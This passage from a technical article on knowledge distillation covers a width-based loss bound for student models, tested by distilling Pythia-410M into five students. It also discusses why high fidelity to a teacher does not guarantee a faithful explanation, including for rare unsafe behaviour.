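Even a perfect training method can't make a student match its teacher if the student has too little room. Sarkar and Deka (2026), in *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation*, derive a limit from the width of the student's hidden layer, which is the number of values it passes on for each token. Networks appear to store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features overlapping directions. This works because only a few features are active at once. If each feature is inactive a fraction $\alpha$ of the time, a layer of width $d_S$ can hold about

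$$F_S = d_S\, g(\alpha), \qquad g(\alpha) = \frac{1}{(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

features. The theorem says that the student's loss can't fall below the total importance of the features that don't fit:

$$L^*(d_S) = \sum_{i = F_S + 1}^{F} I_i\,\mathbb{E}[x_i^2],$$

where $F$ is the teacher's number of features, ranked from most to least important, $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$ and $x_i$ is its activation.

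The proof is short because it relies on strong assumptions: the features are sparse, the student keeps the most important ones, and the hidden layer is the main place where information is lost. Any feature that doesn't fit is then lost permanently, and the losses add up. The capacity formula also treats the layer as a random projection, which is only approximately true. Sarkar and Deka proved the result for a single bottleneck, not for networks with many layers.

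For Pythia-410M, a language model of width 1,024, they estimated 28,665 features, each inactive 99.24% of the time, which gives about 27 features per dimension. They distilled the model into five students of equal depth. The table's third column shows the formula's predictions, scaled to fit the measurements. Losses are in nats per token, where 0 means perfect agreement with the teacher.

| Student's width | Features that fit | Loss attributed to width | Measured loss |
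|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.71 | 1.32 |
| 256 | 6,892 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.00 | 0.59 |

Wider students did better, as predicted, but width explains only about half of the loss for the narrowest student and almost none for the widest. The widest student has the teacher's width, depth and vocabulary, so it could match the teacher exactly by copying its weights. Its loss of 0.59 therefore probably comes from the training, which covered only about 490 million tokens. The formula fits the measurements closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.993, but the fit uses only five students.

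The narrowest student kept broad concepts such as French, legal text and computer code, which a simple classifier could detect from the student's activations about as well as from the teacher's. Sarkar and Deka conclude that the loss comes from thousands of fine details.

By the same formula, a readable student may also need to be much wider, because overlapping features are hard to read and a designer might want to give each feature its own dimension. Such a student would need a width of 28,665 to hold everything, instead of about 1,065. This helps to explain why Gao and colleagues' models improve as they get wider.

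### Same answers, different computation

Fidelity is the agreement between a student's outputs and its teacher's. Faithfulness is a stronger property, because a faithful explanation must describe the computation that actually takes place. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) defines a circuit as faithful if removing every connection outside it leaves the model's behaviour on the task unchanged. That test compares a circuit with the model that contains it. A student is a separate model, so applying an explanation of the student to the teacher requires further evidence.

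Suppose a teacher takes three yes-or-no inputs, $a$, $b$ and $c$. It first computes $h = a \text{ AND } b$, then answers $h \text{ AND } c$. A student computes $a \text{ AND } b \text{ AND } c$ in one step. The two agree on all eight possible inputs, so the student's fidelity is perfect. But the student has no counterpart to $h$, so it can't be used to predict how the teacher's answer changes when $h$ is altered directly. For example, when $a$ is "no" and $c$ is "yes", forcing $h$ to "yes" changes the teacher's answer from "no" to "yes".

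Something similar happens with cross-layer transcoders, which replace parts of a language model with more readable features so that researchers can trace its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports an experiment on a small logical model whose true circuit was known. The transcoders could turn a multi-step computation into a sum of one-step shortcuts with the same behaviour.

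Testing on unusual inputs gives some evidence that two models share a mechanism, but doesn't prove it. In an online discussion of such replacements, Lange gives the example of two models that multiply any numbers perfectly. One could use repeated addition and the other the method taught in school, and their answers would always match. Gao and colleagues' bracket error is limited evidence for the same reason. Long lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability, which suggests a shared mechanism, but a dense model could fail on long lists for another reason.

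How much this matters depends on which model people use. When Lu and colleagues' formulas control the radio cell, the teacher's reasoning no longer affects any phone, so the formulas only have to perform well enough, even if they aren't faithful to that reasoning. An engineer who reads them is reading part of the system that makes the decisions. Only the networks that compute the concepts and the safety checks are left to explain.

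If the teacher stays in use, a student's high fidelity can be misleading. Suppose a language model behaves dangerously on 1 input in 1,000. A student that agrees with it on 99.9% of inputs could miss every one of those cases and look safe. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged sparse model on a narrow set of safety-relevant inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. This would take less compute and put more of the rare cases into the training data. Researchers would still need to test the student's explanations by making the corresponding edits to the teacher and checking whether its behaviour changes as predicted.

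In science, researchers may want to explain a natural system, such as the brain, rather than the teacher or the student. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, propose using knowledge distillation to help build understandable models of how brains control behaviour. They argue that black-box models should inform these models rather than replace them as the main source of explanation. A student could compute differently from its teacher and still be right about the brain, provided it predicts what happens when researchers intervene on real neurons.
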